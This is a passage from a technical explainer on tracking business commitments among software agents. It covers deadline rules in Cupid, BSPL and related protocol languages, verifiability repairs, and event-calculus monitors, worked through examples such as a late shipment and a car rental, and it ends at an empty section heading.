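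If the shipment is due before day 13 and the log has no shipment when day 13 arrives, the merchant has missed the deadline, and no later row can change that. Under Cupid's rules, too, a query can return a failure to ship only if there is a deadline. Without one, the right end of the interval is infinity, so the failure is dated to infinity, and a query run on any actual day returns only events dated before that day.

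The earliest time an observer can confirm that a promise was kept differs from the earliest time it can confirm that the promise was broken. Mallya and colleagues work this out for two kinds of promise about an interval from d1 to d2. If an agent promises to do something at some moment in the interval, an observer may see the promise kept as early as d1 but cannot be sure until d2 that it was broken. If the agent promises to maintain a condition throughout the interval, such as a working network connection during business hours, an observer may see the promise broken as early as d1 but cannot be sure until d2 that it was kept.

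Chopra and Singh call a commitment finitely expirable if every instance, once created, is detached, discharged or expired within a finite time. It is finitely violable if every detached instance is discharged or violated within a finite time. They prove that a designer can guarantee both by following simple rules about how to write deadlines:

- Every interval in the detach clause must have a finite right end, and if that end depends on an event, the event must be the commitment's own creation.
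- Every interval in the discharge clause must also have a finite right end, which may depend only on the commitment's own creation or detachment.

The rules exclude deadlines that depend on an event that may never occur. For example, suppose either a quote or an advertisement can create a commitment, and payment is due within ten days of the quote. If the merchant only advertises, there is no quote to count from, so the offer never expires.

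Two of the paper's own examples show how easy this mistake is to make. In one, a quote commits the merchant to ship within five days of payment if the customer first commits unconditionally to pay. If the customer commits but never pays, the merchant's commitment is detached but can never be violated, because its deadline depends on the missing payment. This may suit everybody, since the customer is at fault, but it leaves the merchant with a commitment that never ends.

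The other example withholds a discount from customers who use a coupon. Its create clause reads "Quote and Order except Coupon", and the coupon has no deadline. Under Cupid's rules, the absence of a coupon is then dated to infinity, so the discount commitment is never created. Requiring customers to present the coupon within one day of the order would fix this. A clause that relies on something not happening needs a deadline, whether it creates, detaches or discharges the commitment.

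DiscountQuote breaks the first rule because its order has no time limit. Its commitment still ends in finite time, since a payment must refer to an order and the payment has a limit. The rules are sufficient to guarantee such an end, but not necessary. Chopra and Singh also give a version that follows the rules, with the order due within five days of the commitment's creation, the payment within ten, and the shipment within five days of detachment.

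A commitment can be useless to the creditor even if its deadline is finite. Mallya and colleagues call this the warranty paradox. In their example, a company rents out a car on a Friday, guarantees that it will run for two days, and promises a replacement if it doesn't. The company closes for the weekend, so a customer whose car breaks down on Saturday can no longer claim the replacement. Cupid's rules would not catch this problem, because they check that a deadline exists but not whether it leaves the creditor time to use the promise.

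### A late shipment, worked through

Under DiscountQuote, a merchant quotes a unit price of 10 on day 0, and the customer orders five units on day 2. The full price is 50, and the customer must pay at least 90% of it, or 45, before day 10. The customer pays 46 on day 8. The merchant must then ship before day 13 but ships on day 14.

| State | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Created | The quote is dated day 0 | Day 0 |
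| Detached | 46 ≥ 45 and 8 < 10; the latest of days 0, 2 and 8 | Day 8 |
| Expired | A sufficient payment arrived in time | Never |
| Discharged | The only shipment is dated day 14, and 14 is not before 13 | Never |
| Violated | No shipment before day 13; the later of days 8 and 13 | Day 13 |

A violation query run on day 12 does not return this sale, but one run on day 14 or later does. The shipment on day 14 does not change this result because it falls outside the interval.

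Cupid treats these states as events, so one commitment can refer to the state of another. Chopra and Singh use this to write a compensation commitment. The quote creates it, the violation of DiscountQuote detaches it, and a refund of 110% of the payment within nine days of the violation discharges it. In this sale, the quote creates the compensation commitment on day 0 and the violation detaches it on day 13, so the merchant must refund 1.1 × 46 = 50.60 before day 22. A refund of that amount on day 20 would discharge the compensation commitment, but the violation of DiscountQuote would remain on record.

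The customer now has the goods and has made 4.60 on the deal, because the parcel was one day late. If the parties find this too harsh, the designer can add an exception for any shipment made less than eight days after the payment, which here means before day 16. Compensation then depends on the absence of such a shipment, which needs its own deadline, so a customer who never receives the goods can't claim compensation until day 16.

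The refund clause also requires exactly 110%, so a merchant that rounded 50.60 up to 51 would not have discharged it. The refund commitment in *Azorus* avoids this problem by requiring at least the amount paid. However, the protocol for that sale lets the merchant send a shipment or a refund but never both, so a merchant that ships late still owes a refund but can no longer send one.

If the customer pays 44 on day 8, the payment is on time but too small. The 2015 rules don't cover an "except" whose right-hand side has a "where" condition, so they don't determine whether the offer expires. *Custard* adds a rule that treats a payment that fails the condition as a failure to detach at the time of that payment, so the offer expires on day 8. But the customer has until day 10, and these tables allow several payments for one order. If the customer sends a second payment of 46 on day 9, the same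 instance becomes both expired and detached. A designer can avoid this by allowing only one payment per order, as the protocol in *Azorus* does.

Two instalments of 23 don't detach the commitment either, because Cupid compares each payment with 45 separately. *Custard* adds support for sums, but dates each sum to the end of its interval because a later negative entry could reduce the total. The instalments would then count as payment only on day 10.

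Chopra and Singh leave cancellation and release out of the 2015 paper for brevity and say that both are straightforward to add. Without a release operation, if a customer releases the merchant on day 12, the query will still report a violation on day 13. The simplest fix is probably to record releases as messages and list them in the discharge clause as an alternative to shipment.

### What the database has to contain

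The query for violations treats a missing row as proof that the merchant did not ship. Database researchers call this the closed-world assumption, which the doctoral thesis *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) describes as the assumption that the whole database is complete. Under the open-world assumption, nothing is known about how complete the database is, so a missing row does not prove that the merchant failed to ship.

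The thesis also covers databases that are complete only in parts, which is the more realistic case here. To establish the violation in the worked sale, the database must contain every matching shipment dated before day 13, but it can be incomplete for other customers and later dates. Created, detached and discharged don't require completeness in DiscountQuote, because they depend only on rows that are present. If a shipment record is lost, a merchant who shipped on time can therefore appear to have violated the commitment. Losing a payment record can hide a real violation, because the offer then appears to have expired.

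In *Custard*, Chopra and Singh address the problem of reporting a violation too early. If a merchant has until day 13 to ship, and a program finds no shipment on day 9 and reports a violation, the report will be wrong if the merchant ships on day 11. Their rules avoid this by waiting for the deadline. They also state a theorem that results are stable, meaning that once a query has returned an event, it will still return that event after the database has grown.

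The theorem depends on an assumption that its wording leaves out. As stated, it requires only that the later database contain every row of the earlier one. Someone could therefore enter a shipment on day 15 and date it day 12, which would turn the violation into a discharge. The proof rules this out by assuming that, once the deadline has passed, the database already contains every event dated before the deadline. A company that enters its paperwork late or backdates it does not satisfy this assumption.

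Cupid's queries run on a single agent's database, so the dates they use depend on whose database it is. In *Azorus*, each agent timestamps a message by its own clock when it sends or receives it. A shipment notice that the merchant sends on day 12 and the customer receives on day 14 is on time in the merchant's database and late in the customer's. An agent's log can also lack events that the agent had no part in, so it may not be enough to judge another agent's conduct.

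The 2015 paper contains four theorems, each with a short proof sketch, and no experiments. Chopra and Singh were still writing a program to translate Cupid into database queries, and they left the speed of those queries to future work. By the following year they had a working compiler from *Custard* to SQL, the standard database language. The SQL query for a single discharged authorization has dozens of lines and several levels of nesting, and they argue that writing it by hand would be impractical. This is good evidence that the language saves work, but they report no timings on a large log. Chopra and colleagues evaluate *Azorus* by reasoning through examples of code. None of the three papers tests whether designers who use its language write commitments that mean what they intended, and the coupon example suggests this is worth testing.

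## Making sure the messages carry the needed information

A customer can query only its own log, and the messages that settle a commitment may never reach it. In *Azorus*, Chopra and colleagues give a protocol for paying through a bank. The merchant makes an offer, the customer accepts it and instructs the bank to pay, the bank transfers the money to the merchant, and the merchant ships. The customer is the creditor of three commitments:

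- The bank will transfer the money within 2 seconds of the instruction.
- If the transfer occurs within 5 seconds of the offer, the merchant will ship within 5 seconds of the transfer.
- If the merchant violates its commitment to ship, it will refund the payment within 2 seconds.

The bank sends the transfer message only to the merchant, and the merchant sends any refund message only to the bank. Suppose the merchant takes the money and never ships. The customer's log contains the offer, the acceptance and the payment instruction, but not the transfer message. Queries on that log therefore return a violation by the bank and an offer that expired because nobody paid in time. The bank appears to be at fault even though it made the transfer, and the merchant appears to owe nothing.

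The customer's log implies that the bank violates a commitment in every sale, including those that go perfectly. The agent programs in *Azorus* don't have this problem because they are all for the merchant, which sends or receives every message that affects its own commitments.

### How BSPL determines who can send what

An information protocol specifies which messages an agent can send, given the information it already has. The main language for writing one is BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language, which Singh introduced in 2011. A BSPL protocol names the roles and lists the messages, each with a sender, a receiver and some parameters. Every parameter in a message has one of three markings:

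- **in**: the sender must already have a value for it, from a message it has sent or received.
- **out**: the sender must not have a value for it yet, and sets one by sending the message.
- **nil**: the sender must not have a value for it, and sending the message does not set one.

At least one parameter is a key, which identifies a single enactment. Within that enactment, every other parameter can have only one value. If purchase 1 is for a fig, the merchant cannot offer jam under the same number.

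The main example in *An Evaluation of Communication Protocol Languages for Engineering Multiagent Systems* is a purchase with ID as its key.

| Message | Sender | in | out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Customer | None | ID, item |
| Offer | Merchant | ID, item | price |
| Accept | Customer | ID, item, price | decision, address |
| Reject | Customer | ID, item, price | decision, OK |
| Deliver | Merchant | ID, item, address | dropOff |
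| Payment | Customer | ID, price, dropOff | OK |

The order of the rows has no effect. The markings alone determine what each agent can send at each point in a given purchase:

| Latest event | Customer can send | Merchant can send |
|---|---|---|
| None | Request | Nothing |
| Merchant receives Request | Nothing | Offer |
| Customer receives Offer | Accept or Reject | Nothing |
| Customer sends Accept | Nothing | Nothing |
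| Merchant receives Accept | Nothing | Deliver |
| Customer receives Deliver | Payment | Nothing |
| Customer sends Payment | Nothing | Nothing |

Once the customer has sent Accept, its log contains a value for "decision". The customer can then no longer send Reject, which would have to set that value again. No central controller has to enforce this, because either message would come from the customer, which can check its own log. If the customer sends Reject instead, the merchant never learns an address and cannot send Deliver. Reject also sets "OK", the last value the protocol needs to be complete.

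This method fails if two agents can set the same parameter. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) describe a simpler purchase in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols*, in which the customer may pay and the merchant may ship in either order after the request. In a faulty version, the payment and shipping messages both set "paid". If the customer pays while the merchant is shipping, "paid" gets two values. If the payment arrives before the merchant ships, the merchant can't ship, and the purchase never completes.

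A program called Tango finds both errors. It checks that a protocol is safe, meaning that no parameter can get two values, and live, meaning that every enactment can be completed. The correct version allows 12 orders of sending and receiving. Tango reduces these to one representative order and finishes each check in about a millisecond.

The nil marking stops an agent from acting on an option that its log shows is closed. For example, if a shipper's delivery message marks the rejection as nil, a shipper that has received the rejection cannot deliver. A shipper that has not received it still can, because each agent checks only its own log.

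BSPL restricts sending but not receiving, so messages can arrive in any order. A component called an adapter stores the agent's log and computes which messages the agent can send next. For a customer that has requested a fig and some jam but paid only for the fig, the adapter would produce two partly filled messages, a new request and a payment for the jam. The agent's decision logic, which could be ordinary code or a language model, determines whether to complete either.

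Commitments refer to these messages. In *An Evaluation*, Accept commits the customer to pay within three days of delivery, provided the merchant delivers within three days of the acceptance. The merchant is the creditor and sends or receives all three messages, so it can tell from its own log whether the customer complied.

### What older notations could not express

Most earlier notations specify the order of messages directly. *An Evaluation* compares BSPL with four of them. Scribble lists messages in sequence, Trace-C and Trace-F describe the permitted sequences with algebraic expressions, and HAPN uses nested state machines.

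None of the four can fully express the purchase in which payment and shipment may occur in either order. Scribble, Trace-C and Trace-F treat the order as a choice on which both agents must agree. Since neither agent can see the other's choice, these languages reject the protocol as impossible to carry out. HAPN allows either order, but it doesn't allow the payment and shipment to cross in transit, because it treats each message as sent and received at the same moment.

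The older notations also handle simultaneous dealings poorly. If a customer wants the prices of two items, they require the merchant to answer the first request before the customer sends the second. Scribble and Trace-C do not check that the contents of messages are consistent, so a merchant could answer a request for a fig with an offer of jam. HAPN keeps a value fixed once an agent has set it, but relies on all agents seeing every change immediately.

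When three agents are involved, messages can arrive out of order even if those between any two agents always arrive in the order they were sent. Suppose a customer sends an acceptance to the merchant and then a payment instruction to the bank. The bank's transfer may reach the merchant before the acceptance does. Trace-C and Trace-F reject this protocol, while Scribble makes the merchant ignore the transfer until the acceptance arrives. BSPL allows both orders of arrival.

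BSPL meets every criterion in the comparison, but its designer, Singh, is one of the comparison's three authors, who also chose the criteria and gave little weight to existing tools and popularity. The individual results are more persuasive than the overall score because each rests on a protocol of a few lines that a reader can check. The results on message contents and repeated dealings matter most for commitments because Cupid's queries match messages by their IDs and values.

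### Testing whether the creditor can see enough

BSPL ensures that an agent has the information it needs to send a message, but not the information it needs to judge other agents. The bank protocol is valid BSPL, but the customer cannot judge the bank. *Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) proposes a test that a designer can apply before any agent runs. For each commitment, the designer lists the events that could detach or discharge it and checks who can observe them.

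A protocol is strictly verifiable if the debtor and creditor of each commitment can observe all of these events. It is weakly verifiable if each creditor can accept that its commitment was discharged, and each debtor can accept that its commitment was detached. An agent can accept that an event occurred if it observed the event itself or if a trusted agent has claimed that it occurred. Baldoni and colleagues treat such a claim as a dialectical commitment, so an agent that makes a false claim violates a commitment of its own.

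Their main example is home delivery. A shopkeeper commits to a client to deliver goods if the client pays, and a courier makes the delivery. The client and the courier see the delivery but the shopkeeper does not, so the protocol is not strictly verifiable. The repair is a message, such as a tracking update, in which the courier claims to the shopkeeper that it has delivered:

C(courier, shopkeeper, true, deliver)

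The agents also have to adopt a rule that Baldoni and colleagues call social recognition, under which a claim that an event occurred has the same effect on commitments as the event itself. The shopkeeper's commitment then counts as discharged in the shopkeeper's own records too.

The protocol was already weakly verifiable by Baldoni and colleagues' definition, although they say that the claim makes it so. The client, who is the creditor, sees the delivery, and the shopkeeper, who is the debtor, sees the payment. The repair is still useful because a shopkeeper that gets no tracking update can look into the delivery before the client complains.

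The bank protocol fails even the weak test:

| Commitment to the customer | Message that discharges it | Who sends or receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank will transfer the money | Transfer | Bank and merchant |
| Merchant will ship if paid | Shipment | Merchant and customer |
| Merchant will refund if it fails to ship | Refund | Merchant and bank |

The customer can see whether the merchant shipped, but not whether the merchant had been paid and so owed the shipment. Baldoni and colleagues give an algorithm for repairing such protocols. For each relevant event that some participant cannot observe, it picks a participant that can and adds a message in which that participant claims to the others that the event happened. In the bank protocol, the customer then receives one message about the transfer and another about any refund.

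Suppose again that the merchant takes the money and doesn't ship. If the customer's log includes a claim about the transfer, the customer can tell that the bank complied and that the merchant owes the goods. Five seconds later, the customer can infer from the log that the merchant has violated its commitment to ship, and the refund falls due.

The algorithm accepts any observer as the source of a claim, but some have a reason to mislead. The bank could clear itself by claiming a transfer that it never made. The merchant has little reason to make that false claim, because saying it was paid would oblige it to ship. But a dishonest merchant could stay silent to make the bank look guilty, so the safest design may be to ask both.

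A combined protocol must be checked as a whole, even if its parts have passed separately. Baldoni and colleagues prove that combining two weakly verifiable protocols can produce one that is not weakly verifiable, because an event that matters in one may be visible only to participants in the other. They support their approach with proofs and examples but do not report an implementation, and they leave deadlines to future work.

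Deadlines make a missing claim hard to interpret. If the customer receives nothing about the transfer, the bank may not have paid, or it may have paid and the claim is late or missing. Chopra and colleagues describe the same problem in their toolsuite, where a merchant awaiting payment can't tell a delayed message from one the customer never sent. They let the merchant send up to five reminders, one a day. Reminders can prompt an answer, but if none comes, they can't prove why.

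### Working out the extra messages automatically

*Tosca* automates a similar repair. King and colleagues' method takes a BSPL protocol and a set of commitments written in Cupid, and adds messages that forward information to the debtor or creditor that lacks it. In one example, the customer pays an escrow service, and the merchant commits to ship within five time units of that payment. The merchant doesn't see the payment, so it could violate the commitment without knowing the shipment was due. Tosca adds a message in which the customer forwards the payment details to the merchant.

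The method breaks each clause of a commitment down into individual messages. If a clause joins two events with "and" or "or", the agent that lacks information may need to learn about both. If a deadline is measured from another event, the agent may need to learn about that event too. If one of the two agents needs a message that it neither sends nor receives, the original sender forwards it a copy.

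When a commitment has an exception, information must also flow back to the agent that made the commitment. Suppose a shipment discharges a shipper's commitment to a merchant unless somebody reports damage within five time units. The merchant has to learn of the shipment, and the shipper has to learn of any damage report. If a report didn't reach the shipper, it would think it had kept its commitment when the merchant knew it hadn't.

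One commitment can also depend on another. In the escrow example, the service commits to pay the merchant once the merchant has discharged its commitment to ship. The service therefore needs information about both the quote and the shipment, but in the original protocol it receives neither.

Tosca's rules add two messages to the bank protocol, leaving aside the conditions on amounts, which Tosca does not handle. The bank forwards the transfer to the customer, and the merchant forwards any refund. These messages supply the same facts as the claims did, but Tosca always relies on the original sender, so the bank reports on its own performance. The forwarded copy then counts as the original message in the customer's log. Baldoni and colleagues' claims seem better suited to agents with a reason to lie, because they make the sender answerable for a false report.

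King and colleagues sketch proofs of two results. The first is that adding the messages never makes a safe protocol unsafe or a live one unable to finish. The second is that the agents can align their views of a commitment from any point in an enactment by sending further messages. King and colleagues acknowledge that the protocol does not force an agent to send anything.

They also assume that delays don't change the verdict, even though an agent dates a forwarded message by when the agent learns of it. King and colleagues suggest making time limits ten times the largest delay or clock difference. The bank's two-second limit would then require delays of no more than 0.2 seconds.

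### Programming agents in terms of commitments

The bank protocol allows 658 different complete enactments. With *Azorus*, a merchant's programmer can write rules about commitments instead of code for every sequence in which messages might arrive. One rule might be to ship when the merchant's commitment to ship is detached and the item is in stock, and another to refund the money when the refund commitment is detached.

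Azorus translates the Cupid commitments into rules for Jason, a language for programming agents with beliefs, goals and plans. Whenever the agent sends or receives a message, the adapter adds a dated event to the log, recomputes the affected commitments and notifies the agent's program of any change. The program can also look ahead, so a merchant, for example, can find every commitment it will violate within ten seconds unless it ships, and deal with those first.

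The protocol and the commitments prevent different mistakes. A programmer who has only the protocol could write a simple rule such as "ship after the transfer", which would miss the time limit on the transfer. With only the commitments, a slow merchant might send a refund and then the goods. The protocol prevents this because both messages set the same "status" parameter.

A live protocol does not ensure that a sale takes place, even if neither party violates a commitment. If the merchant waits for the transfer and the customer waits for the shipment, both will wait forever. For the sale to happen, one of them has to trust the other enough to go first.

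### Changes in Langshaw and Peach

BSPL designers often have to invent parameters, such as "decision", whose main job is to block other messages. Singh, Christie and Chopra (2024), in *Langshaw*, let the designer state authority and conflict directly. A Langshaw protocol describes actions on a shared record, with three kinds of rule:

- **Sayso** ranks the agents that may set a value. In the purchase example, the customer has priority over the item and the merchant over the price.
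- **Nono** makes two actions incompatible, such as accepting and rejecting.
- **Nogo** lets one action prevent another later, but not the reverse.

A compiler turns this description into BSPL for agents that keep separate logs. It expresses conflicts with nil markings and adds messages that an agent with higher authority can use to let another agent set a value. The compiler also decides which values each agent receives, namely those that appear in actions the agent can perform and those the protocol needs in order to be complete.

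This second rule can help creditors and debtors. The purchase example counts as complete after a rejection or a delivery, so the merchant learns of the shipper's delivery. Adding the transfer to the bank protocol's completion requirements should also ensure that the customer learns of it. But the compiler does not analyze commitments, so the designer would have to notice the gap first.

Singh and colleagues tested their checking program on 13 small protocols. On a laptop, the average time to check that a protocol was live ranged from 0.2 milliseconds to 0.9 seconds, and the purchase took about half a second. The program also flagged as unsafe a version of the purchase that lacks the conflict between accepting and rejecting. In that version, a customer can accept, wait until the merchant has instructed the shipper, and then reject the goods just as the shipper delivers them. These results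 show the checks are practical for small protocols, but the paper includes no test of whether designers make fewer mistakes with Langshaw than with BSPL.

Chopra, Christie and Singh (2026), in *Peach*, use Langshaw to separate an agent's decisions from the place where the shared state is kept. The programmer writes code that asks which actions are possible and attempts some of them. One of three adapters then carries out the attempts:

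| Adapter | Where the state is kept | How it settles attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Batched | Shared store | Together, at the end of a time window |
| Instantaneous | Shared store | One at a time, as they arrive |
| Asynchronous | Each agent's own log | Through BSPL messages, including requests for approval |

Suppose a customer tries to accept at a price of 100 while the merchant tries to quote 90. If both attempts fall in the same batch, the merchant's quote succeeds because the merchant has priority over the price. The customer's attempt fails, but the customer can try again at 90. With the instantaneous adapter, whichever attempt arrives first succeeds, so the sale could go ahead at 100. With separate logs, the customer's adapter must request the merchant's approval to set the price, and the attempt fails if the merchant has already quoted. Switching adapters can therefore change the outcome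 even when the agents' code stays the same.

A shared store would solve the customer's original problem if the customer could read the transfer there, but someone would have to run the store and decide who may read it. Chopra and colleagues built prototypes of all three adapters but report no measurements of their speed or reliability.

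## Tracking commitments as events arrive

A query on a finished log can show that a merchant shipped late, but the customer would rather know while there is still time to complain or buy elsewhere. A monitor is a program that reads logged events and reports the state of each commitment, and it can run during the sale. The log is incomplete at that stage because some events have not happened yet. The monitor also has to keep up with new events, and its reports should not need to be retracted later, because people act on them.

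### Events and fluents

Much of the work on this problem uses the event calculus, the logic in which Yolum and Singh restated the commitment operations. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot proposed it in 1986 to describe events, which happen at points in time, and fluents, conditions that events start and end. Once a fluent has started, it holds until an event ends it. *Reactive Event Calculus for Monitoring Global Computing Applications* (Bragaglia, Chesani and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a lamp that starts on. Each press of the switch ends the fluent "light on" if it holds and starts it if it doesn't, so the lamp is on again after presses at times 10, 20, 35 and 55.

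Two axioms express this, with the arrow meaning "if":

holds(f, t) ← initiates(e, f, s) ∧ s < t ∧ ¬clipped(s, f, t)

clipped(s, f, t) ← terminates(e, f, m) ∧ s < m < t

A fluent holds at time t if an event started it at some earlier time s and no event ended it in between. Because s must be earlier than t, a fluent does not yet hold at the instant it starts.

The designer adds rules for the particular domain. For the discounted sale described earlier, one rule might be:

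initiates(pay(a), paid, t) ← holds(ordered(q, p), t) ∧ a ≥ 0.9 × p × q

A payment starts the fluent "paid" only if the customer has already placed an order and the payment is at least 90% of the order's total.

### The commitment axioms

In *Reasoning About Commitments in the Event Calculus*, Yolum and Singh treat each commitment as a fluent. The table gives their main axioms in the notation C(x, y, r, u), where r is "true" if the commitment is unconditional.

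| Step | When it applies | Effect of event e |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor x performs e, which the protocol defines as creating the commitment | Starts C(x, y, r, u) |
| Detach | C(x, y, r, u) holds and e starts r | Ends C(x, y, r, u) and starts C(x, y, true, u) |
| Discharge | C(x, y, true, u) holds and e starts u | Ends C(x, y, true, u) |
| Discharge early | C(x, y, r, u) holds and e starts u | Ends C(x, y, r, u) |

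Written out, the second half of the detach axiom is:

initiates(e, C(x, y, true, u), t) ← happens(e, t) ∧ holds(C(x, y, r, u), t) ∧ initiates(e, r, t)

The axiom requires the antecedent to start while the commitment exists. Yolum and Singh show how this can fail in a run of NetBill where the customer pays first. The merchant then sends the goods, which commits it to sending a receipt if the customer pays. But the customer has already paid, so no later event starts "paid" and the commitment stays conditional. The merchant therefore never owes the receipt, which contains the key the customer needs to use the goods.

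Yolum and Singh wrote these axioms to plan protocol runs and did not investigate compliance. Their commitments have no deadlines, so a monitor that used only these axioms could not report that a merchant was late until somebody declared the sale finished.

### Storing intervals

Programs usually answer questions in the event calculus by reasoning backwards. To find out whether the merchant owes the goods on day 9, a program looks for an event that created the commitment and then for any event that ended it. When another event arrives, the program has to start again. Programmers had found faster methods, but *A Logic-Based, Reactive Calculus of Events* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2010) describes these as ad hoc and lacking formal guarantees.

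Federico Chesani, Paola Mello, Marco Montali and Paolo Torroni designed the reactive event calculus to provide both speed and guarantees, and presented it in 2009 in *Commitment Tracking via the Reactive Event Calculus*. The program stores the intervals during which each fluent has held, an idea from Chittaro and Montanari's cached event calculus. An interval is open while the fluent still holds and closed once it stops holding. A new event usually closes a few open intervals and starts a few others, so the program doesn't have to update the rest. To find out whether a fluent holds on day 9, the program looks for a stored interval that contains day 9.

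In Yolum and Singh's version, the commitment itself is the fluent, so it stops holding when the debtor fulfils or cancels it. Later versions use a separate fluent for each state of a commitment, such as "active" or "violated", so the monitor can still show how the commitment ended.

### Deadlines, amounts and compensation

The fullest version is by Chesani, Mello and colleagues (2012), in *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus*. It covers both kinds of promise that Mallya and colleagues distinguish: doing something between times t1 and t2, and maintaining a condition throughout that interval. For a promise to do something, the rule for violation is:

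initiates(any event, violated(c), t) ← active(c, t) ∧ t > t2

If the commitment c is still active when an event occurs at a time t > t2, the debtor has missed the deadline. Chesani, Mello and colleagues had earlier used t ≥ t2 in *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments with Reactive Event Calculus*. Under that rule, a merchant that shipped at t2, the last permitted moment, would both discharge and violate its commitment.

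The main example in the 2012 paper is a car rental. John rents a car from day 10 to day 20 at $50 a day, and signing the contract commits him to pay $500 for the ten days. His secretary pays, which counts because the designer's rule accepts payment from anyone. When the car breaks down on day 13, the agency owes John $200 and must replace the car by day 15. It does so on day 18, so it also owes $20 for each of the three days' delay, a total of $60 that nobody could calculate until the new car arrived.

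Yolum and Singh let only the debtor create or discharge a commitment. Chesani and colleagues let the designer decide who can do each, and give the example of a father who creates a commitment for his son by ordering him to do his homework. Letting others create a debtor's commitments may suit an organisation with a chain of command, but in an open marketplace the designer would need to write the rules so that only the debtor's own messages can bind it.

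The 2012 version has separate states for "cancelled" and "violated", and a debtor can cancel at any time before the deadline if the designer has provided a message for it. A merchant that has taken the customer's money could therefore cancel on the last day and never appear as a violator. A designer who regards this as a breach has to count cancelled commitments as violations too, or require compensation for cancelling.

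The other choice is when to treat a breach as settled. In *Monitoring Time-Aware Social Commitments*, a commitment becomes "compensated" as soon as the debtor owes compensation, even before it has provided any. Chesani and colleagues mention the alternative of waiting until the debtor has provided it. Waiting seems better for judging compliance, since otherwise a merchant's breach could count as settled even if the merchant never provided the compensation. The 2012 version avoids this problem by leaving the original commitment violated and creating a separate commitment for the compensation.

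### The late shipment, event by event

In the sale with the late shipment, the customer pays on day 8 and the merchant must ship before day 13. In whole days, the merchant can ship from day 9 to day 12, inclusive. A monitor would process the sale as follows.

| Day | Event | Change to the stored intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Merchant quotes | The conditional commitment starts |
| 2 | Customer orders | "Ordered" starts, and the commitment does not change |
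| 8 | Customer pays 46 | "Paid" starts, because 46 ≥ 45; the conditional commitment ends and the merchant owes a shipment by day 12 |
| 13 | Clock event | "Active" ends and "violated" starts, because 13 > 12; the merchant now owes a refund |
| 14 | Merchant ships | "Shipped" starts, and the violation stands |

Neither party sends anything on day 13. The monitor does nothing between events, so without the clock event it would show the shipment as still due until day 14, when the shipment would trigger the rule for violation. If the merchant never shipped and no other event occurred, the monitor would never report the breach. Chesani and colleagues suggest setting an alarm for the instant after each deadline. The alternative is a regular tick, but then the monitor can report a breach late by up to the time between ticks, and it has to process every tick as an extra event.

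A missing clock event can also cost the creditor money. In the car rental, the agency owes the extra $60 only if its failure to replace the car is already recorded as a violation when the new car arrives. The published list has no events between day 14 and day 18. Under the printed axioms, the replacement on day 18 would start the fluent "violated", but the fluent would not hold until after that instant, so the agency would owe nothing extra. The paper reports that John gets the $60, so the actual run presumably included a clock event missing from the list.

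The replay would also go wrong if the merchant shipped early. Suppose it ships on day 6 and the customer pays on day 8. The payment would create a new commitment to ship between days 9 and 12, and the earlier shipment would not count towards it. On day 13 the monitor would report a violation, even though the merchant had shipped before it had to. Yolum and Singh's axiom for early discharge covers this case, but the 2012 version has no equivalent. Chesani and colleagues acknowledge that only events after a commitment's creation can discharge it, and say that the rules would be easy to extend. Any marketplace that allows merchants to ship before payment would need that extension.

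### What the proofs guarantee

Chesani and colleagues prove that the 2009 program is sound and complete, meaning that it derives all the answers that follow from its axioms and no others. The proof doesn't cover the rules that a designer gives the program. In the paper's example, a supplier must repair a printer by day 15 or pay $10 for each day of delay. The technician comes on day 19, and the paper reports a penalty of $40. But the printed rule subtracts the day of the repair from the deadline, so a sound program would calculate −$40.

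The program's answers are also provably irrevocable. When a new event arrives, closed intervals stay as they are. Open intervals can end and new ones can start only after the latest event already in the log. Later events therefore cannot erase a violation that the monitor has reported.

This result depends on several assumptions:

- Events reach the monitor in the order in which they happened.
- The designer's rules refer only to the present and the past.
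- Each fluent has specific values when it starts.
- No rule depends on a fluent not holding.

The last assumption excludes some useful rules, such as one that reports a violation when a car is not working. Bragaglia and colleagues mention only the first two assumptions when they describe the result three years later.

The 2012 paper illustrates the need for specific values with the example of a husband who commits to having some food ready for dinner, without saying which. He buys pizza at time 20 and chicken at time 30. At time 20, the monitor reports that he has kept his commitment with pizza. At time 30, it adds that he may have kept it with chicken instead, so if his wife had complained about the pizza in between, she would have to reconsider her complaint.

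### When an event is logged late

The assumption that events arrive in the order they happen is the hardest to meet in practice. Suppose the merchant shipped on day 12, but its warehouse enters the shipment on day 14 with the correct date. By then the monitor has reported a violation and the merchant owes a refund.

Bragaglia and colleagues describe a simple way to handle this. The program goes back to day 12, removes the later events and the intervals that depend on them, adds the shipment, and replays the events it removed. When it reaches the clock event on day 13, the merchant no longer owes a shipment, so the violation and the commitment to refund disappear. If the merchant had already paid the refund, the payment would remain in the log with no commitment requiring it.

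The corrected record is right if the warehouse is honest, but the report on day 13 turned out to be open to revision. Cervesato, Montanari and Provetti (1993) observed the same problem in the event calculus, where new information about the order of events can make it impossible to derive intervals that were derived earlier. A marketplace could wait a day or two after each deadline before acting on a violation, which would give late entries time to arrive but delay the customer's refund.

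### Events that nobody recorded

The event calculus, like Cupid's queries, assumes that an event missing from the log did not happen. Yolum and Singh make this assumption for a whole run, but a monitor can make it only about the past.

The reactive event calculus runs on SCIFF, a logic programming system that checks logs against expected events. SCIFF can read a log as open, closed or semi-open. The table shows how each reading treats a shipment due by day 12 that is not in the log.

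| Reading | Day 9 | Day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Open: any event may still turn up | Pending | Pending |
| Closed: the log is finished | Violated | Violated |
| Semi-open: the past is complete, the future is not | Pending | Violated |

Only the semi-open reading gives the right answer on both days, and Chesani and colleagues use it for monitoring. Unlike the others, though, it fails when somebody logs an event late.

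The assumption affects more than shipments, because a fluent holds until a logged event ends it. If the customer releases the merchant by telephone and nobody records the call, the commitment stays active and the monitor later reports a violation.

When a commitment is to keep something true, a missing record helps the debtor instead. In the car rental, the fluent "car works" stops holding when the customer notifies the agency of a breakdown. If the car breaks down on day 11 and John reports it on day 13, it counts as working until day 13. If he never reports it, the agency will appear to have kept its guarantee. Debtors have good reason to record shipments and payments but gain nothing by recording a breakdown, so the creditor needs some way to record it.

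### The programs and their speed

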